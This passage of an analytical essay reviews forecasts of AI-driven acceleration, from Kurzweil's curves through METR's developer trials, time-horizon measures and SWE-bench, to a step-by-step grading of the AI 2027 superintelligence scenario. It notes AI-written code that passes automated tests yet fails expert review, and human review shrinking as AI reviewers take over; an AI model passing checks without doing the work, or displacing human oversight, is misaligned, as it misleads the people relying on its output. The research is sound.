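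A modeller can thus predict explosive growth or rule it out by choosing the equation. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, observes that economists have usually picked equations for the growth of knowledge that rule out explosive growth, because they considered it unrealistic.

### Kurzweil's doubly exponential curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers built during the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 and every two years from 1950 to 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. Kurzweil concluded that computing grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He considered this one case of a general law of evolution, in which each stage supplies better tools for the next.

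Any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 for this reason. But he argued that whenever one technology is exhausted, a new one replaces it, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be next.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge and that the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to computing power. This loop alone gives an ordinary exponential. To get the second exponential, Kurzweil adds spending on computers, which grows at a fixed rate. The growth rate of computing power therefore rises because of an outside input, although he could reply that better technology also enriches the economy that pays for the computers.

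This model never reaches infinity, unlike the other three. Kurzweil noted that slightly different equations would do so, but he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. His "Singularity" is a period of change too fast for unaided people to follow.

| | Main conditions | Predicted growth | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | Machines match computer scientists; computing keeps getting cheaper; spending continues | Infinite 11 years after machines match the research community | about 2036 |
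| Yudkowsky | Researchers run on the computers they improve; each doubling needs the same amount of thought | Infinite after four years | none |
| Moravec | Computers do more and more of the research; ideas multiply one another's effects | Infinite | none |
| Kurzweil | New technologies replace exhausted ones; spending grows exponentially | Doubly exponential | $1,000 buys the power of one brain in 2023 and of all human brains in 2049 |

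### Computing prices since 2000

The formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth century gives 2.5 billion calculations a second for $1,000 in 2000, which was about right for the best desktop processors. The next table compares its values for later years with Nvidia graphics cards, using launch prices and standard 32-bit arithmetic.

| Year | Formula, per $1,000 | Graphics card, per $1,000 | Difference |
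|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.1 trillion | 2.7 trillion (GTX 480) | card 2.4 times ahead |
| 2020 | 1,100 trillion | 43 trillion (RTX 3080) | card 27 times behind |
| 2025 | 50,000 trillion | 52 trillion (RTX 5090) | card nearly 1,000 times behind |

The comparison is rough. It favours Kurzweil by leaving out the cost of the rest of the computer, but it also counts only 32-bit arithmetic, which works against him because he assumed that less precise calculations would come to dominate, as they have in AI. Even with its fastest four-bit arithmetic, the 2025 card falls short of the formula by a factor of about 60.

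Kurzweil's curve fit the data well for the first decade, largely because graphics chips with many small processors replaced single fast processors, a shift broadly consistent with his account of successive technologies. Growth then slowed, although the curve predicted that it would speed up. In the 32-bit figures, price-performance doubled about every three and a half years between 2010 and 2025, while his formula required a doubling in less than a year. He forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain in 2023. This fell short by a factor of about 200, based on his 2005 estimate that the brain performs 10,000 trillion calculations a second.

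Moravec (1998) made a lower estimate of the brain's power, 100 trillion instructions a second, by comparing the retina with computer vision programs that do a similar job and scaling the result up to the whole brain. A single $2,000 graphics card from 2025 roughly matches that. Ten thousand of them would cost $20 million, compared with the $100 million that Solomonoff predicted for his artificial community. Under Kurzweil's estimate, the hardware would cost about $1.9 billion. Solomonoff's hardware forecast was therefore reasonable, given how uncertain the brain's power is, but the machines would also need the right software to act as a community of computer scientists.

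### How people graded Kurzweil

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He counted 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they came true within a year or two of that date. Admirers often repeat the combined figure of 86%.

One software engineer graded an online list of Kurzweil's predictions, cited in an article that repeated the 86% figure, and found only 7% of them accurate. He thought Kurzweil habitually rounded figures up. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil predicted that life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year by 2011. He wrote that it was already rising by almost half a year every year, but the actual gain at the time was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

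Stuart Armstrong, whose study with Sotala covered dated AI forecasts in general, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions on a five-step scale from true to false. Their verdicts on the predictions for 2009 were split roughly evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong then divided Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers returned ratings. More than half of those ratings were plainly "false".

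The 86% and 7% figures come from different lists judged by different standards, so the gap between them exaggerates the disagreement. Armstrong's results are the most informative of the three because many people applied the same scale and none of them had made the predictions. The results also show that the forecasts were less accurate at longer range, as expected if Kurzweil overestimated the growth rate.

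Some of Kurzweil's predictions were good. In 1990 he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by about 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. In a 2001 essay he predicted that supercomputers would reach 20,000 trillion calculations a second by 2010, and the fastest passed that mark by 2013. In the same essay he expected computers to read and understand text on their own by the 2010s, and language models became good at this a few years later than he predicted.

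His two best-known dates are still in the future. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has often predicted that AI will match people at every task by 2029. He expects the Singularity in 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. If the first date proves right, his forecast of AI will have succeeded, but that won't vindicate the doubly exponential curve. On that curve, a brain's worth of computing was supposed to be cheap, but AI companies have reached their present systems partly by spending enormous sums on chips.

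### Eighteen times as many researchers

Progress in chips also needed a growing number of people. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling chip density had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so the figure includes spending on equipment as well as staff. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), this means that research productivity in the industry fell by about 6.8% a year. Density grew at a constant 35% a year, according to a summary by the American Economic Association (2020). Bloom and colleagues conclude that large increases in research effort offset the falling productivity.

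Equitable Growth's commentary *Must-Read* questions whether this counts as ideas getting harder to find. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling had to add as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it is not surprising that it needed more people. The objection to the wording is fair, since exponential growth is not a natural baseline. But Solomonoff and Moravec both wrongly assumed that a fixed number of people could sustain exponential growth.

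Growth was so steady partly because the industry planned it. Chip makers, their suppliers and their customers worked to a shared timetable based on Moore's law, and firms that expected to fall behind hired more engineers. Randy Isaac of IBM, whom Kurzweil cites, similarly called Moore's law a set of industry expectations and goals, although Kurzweil suspected a deeper cause. Better design software made the larger teams more productive but did not replace them, and the software had to handle more complicated chips with each generation.

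With steady growth, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. The same figures therefore give an r of about 5 (35% divided by 6.8%), far above the threshold of 1. If computers could have supplied all of the research effort, chip density should have accelerated sharply. The lack of a machine that could do the research, rather than low returns to research, prevented an explosion. Even with such a machine, factories and experiments would have remained bottlenecks.

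This estimate of r should be treated with caution because part of the measured effort is equipment and trial production, which faster computers cannot simply replace. It also covers a period when transistors could still be made much smaller. It does not apply to AI software, for which researchers have to measure returns separately.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined a closed loop in which Intel's engineers, customers and factories all ran at the speed of the company's own chips. Giving them chips six doublings ahead would then speed up progress 64 times, whereas giving better computers to real engineers, who only use them, might save a month.

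### AI in chip design

Around 2020, AI systems began to take over some of the remaining design work. Google used a machine-learning program, later named AlphaChip, to arrange the large blocks of circuitry on several generations of its AI chips. Other researchers disputed that the program beat conventional tools.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. After checking that the simpler circuit still worked, Google included it in an upcoming AI chip. AlphaEvolve also sped up a routine used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. This is a complete feedback loop, but halving the training time would take about 70 successive gains of that size.

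Investors are betting on much larger gains. In January 2026 they put $300 million into Ricursive Intelligence, a company founded by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, two leaders of the AlphaChip work. The founders want AI to design chips that train better AI, which would then design better chips.

Design is only part of the cycle, however. Suppose a new chip takes 18 months to design and six months to manufacture and test. If AI cut the design time to zero, new chips could appear four times as often, but further improvements in AI would not increase that pace unless they also shortened manufacturing and testing.

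## Automated programming as forecast since 1960 and as measured now

AI systems are software, so a machine that programs well could improve its successor without waiting for a factory to build anything. The accelerations imagined in *Life*'s 1970 article and Vinge's 2007 talk both depended on this step. Programmers had been trying to automate their work since the early 1950s. They succeeded several times, and each time the job changed instead of disappearing.

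### From compilers to programming without programmers

The first programmers wrote individual machine instructions, usually as numbers. At the time, "automatic programming" meant getting the computer to produce those instructions from something easier to write. In 1952 Grace Hopper's team at Remington Rand did this with A-0, which put programs together from a library of ready-made routines. At IBM, John Backus and his colleagues designed FORTRAN, a language close to ordinary algebra, and a compiler to translate it into machine instructions. They claimed in their 1954 proposal that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging".

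After IBM released FORTRAN in 1957, Backus's team reported that one early user took a one-day course and then wrote his program in four hours. The compiler turned his 47 statements into about 1,000 machine instructions. The results were wrong, so he corrected the faulty statement and ran the program again. He estimated that coding the job by hand would have taken three days, plus debugging time. The compiler wrote all of the machine instructions and made him about six times faster, but he still had to debug the program and decide what it should calculate.

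In *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?* (1960), an essay about the company of 1985, Herbert Simon wrote that the programmer's occupation was more likely to become extinct than all-powerful, because computers would increasingly program themselves. By 1985 there were many times more programmers than in 1960. Simon was right that compilers would take over the coding of his day, but cheaper programming made it worthwhile to write more programs, and more complicated ones, so employers needed more programmers.

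James Martin, a consultant who had worked at IBM, argued in *Application Development Without Programmers* (1981) that office workers would build their own programs with query languages, report generators and similar tools. The user would describe the result, and the software would work out the steps. Spreadsheets came closest to this. With VisiCalc, released in 1979, an accountant could build a financial model that would once have needed a programmer. Database query languages also spread widely, but mostly as another skill that programmers had to learn.

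Each of these tools moved the programmer's work up a level. Compilers chose the machine instructions so that people could write formulas and procedures. With query languages, people described the data they wanted instead of the steps for finding it. Since 2022, AI autocomplete tools have suggested the next few lines for people to accept or correct. AI agents now write, run and repair whole changes while people set the tasks and judge the results. Full automation would need a machine that can also set the tasks and judge the results.

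### Brooks's objection

Frederick Brooks, who had managed IBM's OS/360 operating system project, predicted in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that no single development would make programmers ten times more productive within a decade. To explain why better tools kept disappointing people, he distinguished the accidental difficulty of programming, which comes from having to express an idea in a form the computer accepts, from the essential difficulty, which comes from the idea itself. Programmers must work out exactly what the program should do in every case, when its many parts affect one another and the requirements keep changing. Brooks quoted the computer scientist David Parnas, who considered "automatic programming" a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the one then available.

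If accidental work takes up a share s of a programmer's time, a tool that removes all of it makes the programmer at most 1/(1 − s) times faster. The limit is a factor of two at s = 0.5 and a factor of ten at s = 0.9. Brooks thought that compilers and other tools had already removed most of the accidental work, and that it made up less than nine-tenths of the remaining effort.

Brooks's forecast for the following decade is widely regarded as correct. But his argument applies only to tools that help people express a design. A modern coding agent that receives a vague request may choose the data structures, notice that two requirements conflict and propose a solution. These tasks are part of what Brooks called essential work, so his argument does not permanently limit what AI can contribute. It does imply that gains will be disappointing as long as people have to do the essential work.

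### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might write essentially all of it within twelve. Those periods ended in September 2025 and March 2026. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the larger design decisions.

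Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. In October 2025 he argued that the 90% forecast had already come true within Anthropic and at some of its customers. Anthropic's later figure for the whole company is lower. Chan and colleagues report that the AI share of approved code there rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

Figures from elsewhere vary widely, partly because they count different things. Many are shares of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source code collections from organisations that develop AI and found traces of AI use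 in 17% of recent pull requests. The true share is probably higher, since developers can use AI without leaving a trace.

| Where | When | AI share | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | mid-2024 | 50% | characters that programmers accept from autocomplete |
| Google | October 2024 | over 25% | new code that AI generates and engineers accept |
| Google | October 2025 | nearly half | the same |
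| Google | April 2026 | 75% | the same |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | over 80% | approved code |
| Company studied by He and colleagues | April 2026 | about 90% | pull requests the company labels as AI-written |
| Open-source AI projects | 2026 | 17% | pull requests with traceable AI use |

Amodei's forecast was wrong for software as a whole and too early even for his own company, where the reported share of AI-written code was still "over 80%" eight months after the deadline. But it was much closer than the forecasts of Simon's era. A few companies started with almost no AI-written code and got most of the way to 90% in little more than a year.

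Google's two figures for 2024 show how much the definition matters. The company got 50% by counting the characters programmers accepted from autocomplete as a share of all the characters they accepted or typed, excluding pasted text. A few months later, its chief executive put the share at just over a quarter of new code. Neither figure is wrong, but comparing companies is meaningless if they use different measures.

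Measures of this kind do not show how much faster the work gets done. Suppose a programmer spends 30% of the day writing code and the rest on meetings, design, testing and review. If AI writes all of the code instantly, Brooks's formula gives a speed-up of 1.43 times. The gain would be smaller if the programmer needed extra time to check the AI's work, or larger if AI also helped with the other tasks. The share of code written by AI also doesn't count the deletion of unnecessary code, and it rises if the AI writes more code than the task needs.

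Compilers show these limits most clearly. They have generated nearly all machine instructions for decades, but nobody counts those instructions in the share of code written by AI, because "code" now means whatever people were still writing when the tool arrived.

### METR's two trials with experienced developers

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) measured speed directly with a controlled experiment. They gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task, and those with AI tools finished about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error. METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then ran a more realistic test in which developers did their own work on their own projects.

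Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict quality standards. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI.
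2. The equivalent of a coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on a task. There were 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average.
3. The developers recorded how long they worked on each task, including changes after review. When they could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin toss, they could not make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces. They expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, while economists and machine-learning experts forecast reductions of 39% and 38%. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

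The researchers tested 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of the code and the AI's unreliability. These conditions did not apply to Google's trial, where the engineers worked on an assigned task, so the two results are compatible.

A participant in the METR trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they did not submit important or daunting tasks, to avoid having to do them without AI. They also left out large open-ended tasks where AI might have helped more. If others did the same, the trial made AI look worse than it was.

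The slowdown applies to tools from early 2025 and no longer describes the present. The trial's more lasting result is that experienced developers can be wrong even about whether a tool helps or hinders them. After finishing, they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Many estimates of AI's effect on research, including a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, rely on engineers' self-reports.

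METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time, according to METR (2026), tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

By then, many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an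 agent worked, could not easily say how long a task had taken.

METR concluded that its estimate was probably too low and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. However, it considered the data very weak evidence of how much faster. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and people. Under assumptions that deliberately favour AI, the estimated speed-up rises from about 6% to 20%. This calculation still extrapolates from the people who took part, so it cannot rule out much larger gains among those who refused.

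Fair tests of AI tools will become harder to run as AI improves, because the more useful a tool is, the fewer people will agree to work without it. A test of compilers would have the same problem today, because hardly anyone would agree to write machine instructions by hand for comparison.

### A company that set out to double its output

Studies of ordinary work avoid the recruitment problem, but they cannot isolate AI's effect as cleanly. The company that He and colleagues studied sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use and gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

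The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31.

AI may not account for all of this increase. To estimate its part, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This gave their preferred estimate of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave about 1.14 and 1.18 times, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue, plausibly, that the stricter methods understate the effect because it grows with use. The evidence leaves open whether AI was responsible for most of the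 doubling in the company's output.

The developers do not seem to have met the target by gaming it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting the work into more requests would have made them smaller. Features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But none of these checks measures the value of the additional code.

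Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022. In older projects, the increase was only 12% and statistically uncertain. This fits METR's first trial, in which experts worked on large, mature projects and gained nothing from AI.

Human code review did not keep pace. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to read. The share of requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but this measure would not reveal code that works but is hard to maintain.

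*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports a similar but less certain pattern in open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. That gap disappears when the analysis weights contributors differently, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

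### From lines of code to finished software

More pull requests do not always lead to more finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, as they adopted three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. They compared each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

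| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that this is partly because agents working alone cannot publish releases. The study measures public code, so it may miss gains in software that companies write for their own use.

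Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks in the work that people still do after the code is written. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, so one is a poor substitute for the other. At that elasticity, if code and human review start out equally important to a stage of production and the amount of review stays fixed, doubling the code raises the stage's output by about 21%, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%. This is a softer version of Brooks's argument, with an estimate in place of his guess about accidental work.

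The researchers also examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but the total use that new apps received in their first three months had not. The additional apps may have been poor, or users may need time to find good ones, and the data can't be used to tell which. In either case, a rise in the number of apps is a doubtful sign of progress if the additional apps go unused.

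For AI research, the relevant output is a better AI system, not an app. A laboratory can use a faster training program immediately without finding customers for it, so the last bottleneck in the marketplace study may matter less there, although someone still has to check the code.

### METR's time horizon

Field studies always describe tools that are several months old. To follow the abilities of new systems more closely, METR measures a time horizon, defined as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

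1. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take.
2. An AI system attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve to the success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the system is expected to succeed half the time.

The curve has the form

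p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls with length. At t = h, the chance is exactly one half. A horizon of two hours therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, give most of the following values.

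| AI system | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | about 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Growth has been extremely fast, but the newest values are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR can estimate a horizon only if its tasks include some that the system can do and enough that it can't, and by early 2026 the best systems were solving some of the hardest tasks. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Harder tasks are expensive to create because someone has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

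The choice of tasks also affects older results. When METR changed its collection of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026). In the revised results, the estimates for systems since 2024 doubled every 89 days, compared with about every seven months in the original study of systems since 2019. In March, METR also corrected a mistake that had inflated its estimates for recent systems by up to a fifth.

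METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

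A shorter doubling time means that growth on this scale has sped up, but it does not show why, since AI companies also increased their spending enormously over the same years. METR has not found the hyperbolic growth of the 1960 population equation. In March 2025 it compared several curves with the data, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola.

Critics doubt that the horizon measures useful work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR agrees that its tasks are unusually tidy. They are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and seldom require dealing with other people. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or contractor, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. These objections weaken any claim that a system with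 a 12-hour horizon can replace a programmer for 12 hours. They do less damage to the trend, because the tasks were just as tidy when the horizon was only four minutes.

It is less clear whether the trend carries over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares it with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in the companies' messier daily work than the charts suggest, and that OpenAI's own 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

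### Code that passes the tests but fails review

The best-known test of AI programming, SWE-bench, has a related problem. The test gives an AI system a real problem report from an open-source project and runs the project's own tests on the solution. According to Clark, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now rates the most widely used version, a set of 500 problems that people have checked, as "Flawed".

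Some of the tests are too strict. OpenAI points out that developers wrote them to check one particular solution, so they can reject others that also work. Other tests are too lenient. METR (2026) asked four developers who maintain three of the projects to review 296 AI-written solutions as they would review a colleague's work. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

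Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of those. Even after METR adjusted for this, about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests would not have been merged. Some did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's standards. Newer systems made fewer serious mistakes, and more of their remaining failures concerned style and quality.

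The AI systems had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after criticism. METR also expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The newest system it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the one-half figure may be out of date. The gap between passing a test and satisfying an expert still matters because it helps to explain how developers could be slower with AI in early 2025, even though AI was already passing about half of these tests.

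### Which parts of programming machines now do

AI does best when a program can check the result automatically. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. According to Clark, the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. AI now does this kind of work, which matters directly to AI research, better than most people.

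Writing code for a clearly described change is also largely automated at the leading AI companies, where some researchers now delegate all of their coding. This usually includes tests and simple bug fixes, but not yet difficult debugging. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI also helps less with large, old programs, where much of the necessary knowledge is in the maintainers' heads.

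Code review is shifting from people to AI without clear evidence that AI does it as well. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed more changes than people did, but that count doesn't measure the quality of the reviews.

People still decide what to build and whether the result is good enough. For its November update, METR tested this judgment by asking AI systems to design new evaluations for its researchers. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This was a small test by one organisation, but it used a task that AI laboratories need done.

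This division follows from how companies train AI systems. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for successful attempts, so it works best when success is quick and easy to check. Tests can check code quickly, while the choice of a research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. Clark thinks the remaining gap may not matter much. In his view, AI can already automate much or even all of AI engineering, and the field advances mostly through routine engineering and only occasionally through a radical new idea. Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that the gap does matter, because a small amount of human work at the end of the process reduced a 180% gain to 30%.

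Simon's self-programming computers have partly arrived, about forty years after the date he gave his imagined company. The first enabling condition, a machine that can do the research task, is now met for much of the coding in AI research but not for all of the judgment that directs it. Under the scoring rule, the old forecasts that automated programming would accelerate progress are only now becoming testable.

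## AI 2027 and other recent forecasts of faster AI research

In April 2025 five forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month account of how AI might take over AI research and lead to superintelligence by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* gives dates and numbers for steps that Good and Vinge had left vague, so the forecast is unusually easy to check. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, previously worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation.

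A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. *AI 2027* therefore did not claim that 2027 was more likely than not. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, so the fairest way to score it is step by step.

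### A multiplier for each stage

AI 2027 follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its research multiplier compares the speed of the company's algorithmic progress with what its researchers would manage without AI. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, which means OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI.

The multiplier in AI 2027 covers only better algorithms. The forecast assumes that roughly half of AI progress comes from algorithms and the rest from more computing power, so a multiplier of 1.5 would speed up overall AI progress by only about 25%.

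The multiplier reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026 and then climbs through four stages, which AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines:

| Stage | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Outperform the company's best programmers at all coding for AI research | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the whole research job better than the best people | August 2027 | 25 |
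| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far surpass the best human researchers | November 2027 | 250 |
| Superintelligence | Far surpass people at every intellectual task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

To have a superhuman coder, a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. That is at least 900 times as much coding labour, yet the multiplier for AI research is only 5. AI 2027 assumed that computing power for experiments would still be scarce, and that people would still have to decide which experiments were worth running, a skill AI researchers call research taste.

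The intelligence explosion in AI 2027 depends on the later multipliers. Three months at a multiplier of 25 would produce about six years of progress at the old pace, and three months at 250 would produce more than 60 years. If the real multipliers are much smaller, the last two stages would take years or decades instead of months, even if the superhuman coder arrives on time.

### How the authors graded 2025

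AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the forecast pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

The percentage compares the actual speed of progress with the predicted speed. In AI 2027, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so its value rose at roughly a third of the predicted pace. Annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. AI 2027 also predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%.

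The graders then combined 15 such comparisons. Averaging them by category gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Treating each prediction separately gave a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The graders preferred the lower range, which made their own forecast look worse. They argued, sensibly, that the main uncertainty is how much ability a given amount of computing power will produce, rather than how much computing power companies will have.

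It was less clear which forecast to compare with actual progress in METR's 80% time horizon. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder on the date in the AI 2027 scenario, but 0.66 times as fast as the line on the published time-horizon graph, which contained an error. A reader who had relied on the graph would reasonably use the lower figure.

Uplift, the gain from using AI in software research, got the lowest score, 17%. It was the prediction that mattered most for the feedback loop, and it had the poorest evidence. A grader explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that the score was so low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the gain in early 2025. AI 2027 was written before METR published the trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. After the revision, the group put the gain at the end of 2025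 at about the level it had originally assumed for the start of the year.

A single percentage for the pace of progress also leaves out errors that aren't about speed. AI 2027 gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, whereas the graders put the real gap between the leading American companies at two months or less. Several of the descriptive predictions were also easy to get right. By the authors' own account, one long passage about how companies train models was already true when it was published.

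In AI 2027, the take-off spans the whole of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. If everything is late by the same proportion, dividing those figures by 0.65 moves the take-off to between late 2027 and mid-2029. But the story mostly extended existing trends in 2025, whereas in 2027 it depends on AI speeding up research, so being 35% slow in 2025 is weak evidence of how slow progress will be in 2027. The authors made one correction for a future change in pace. They expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and moved the take-off to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

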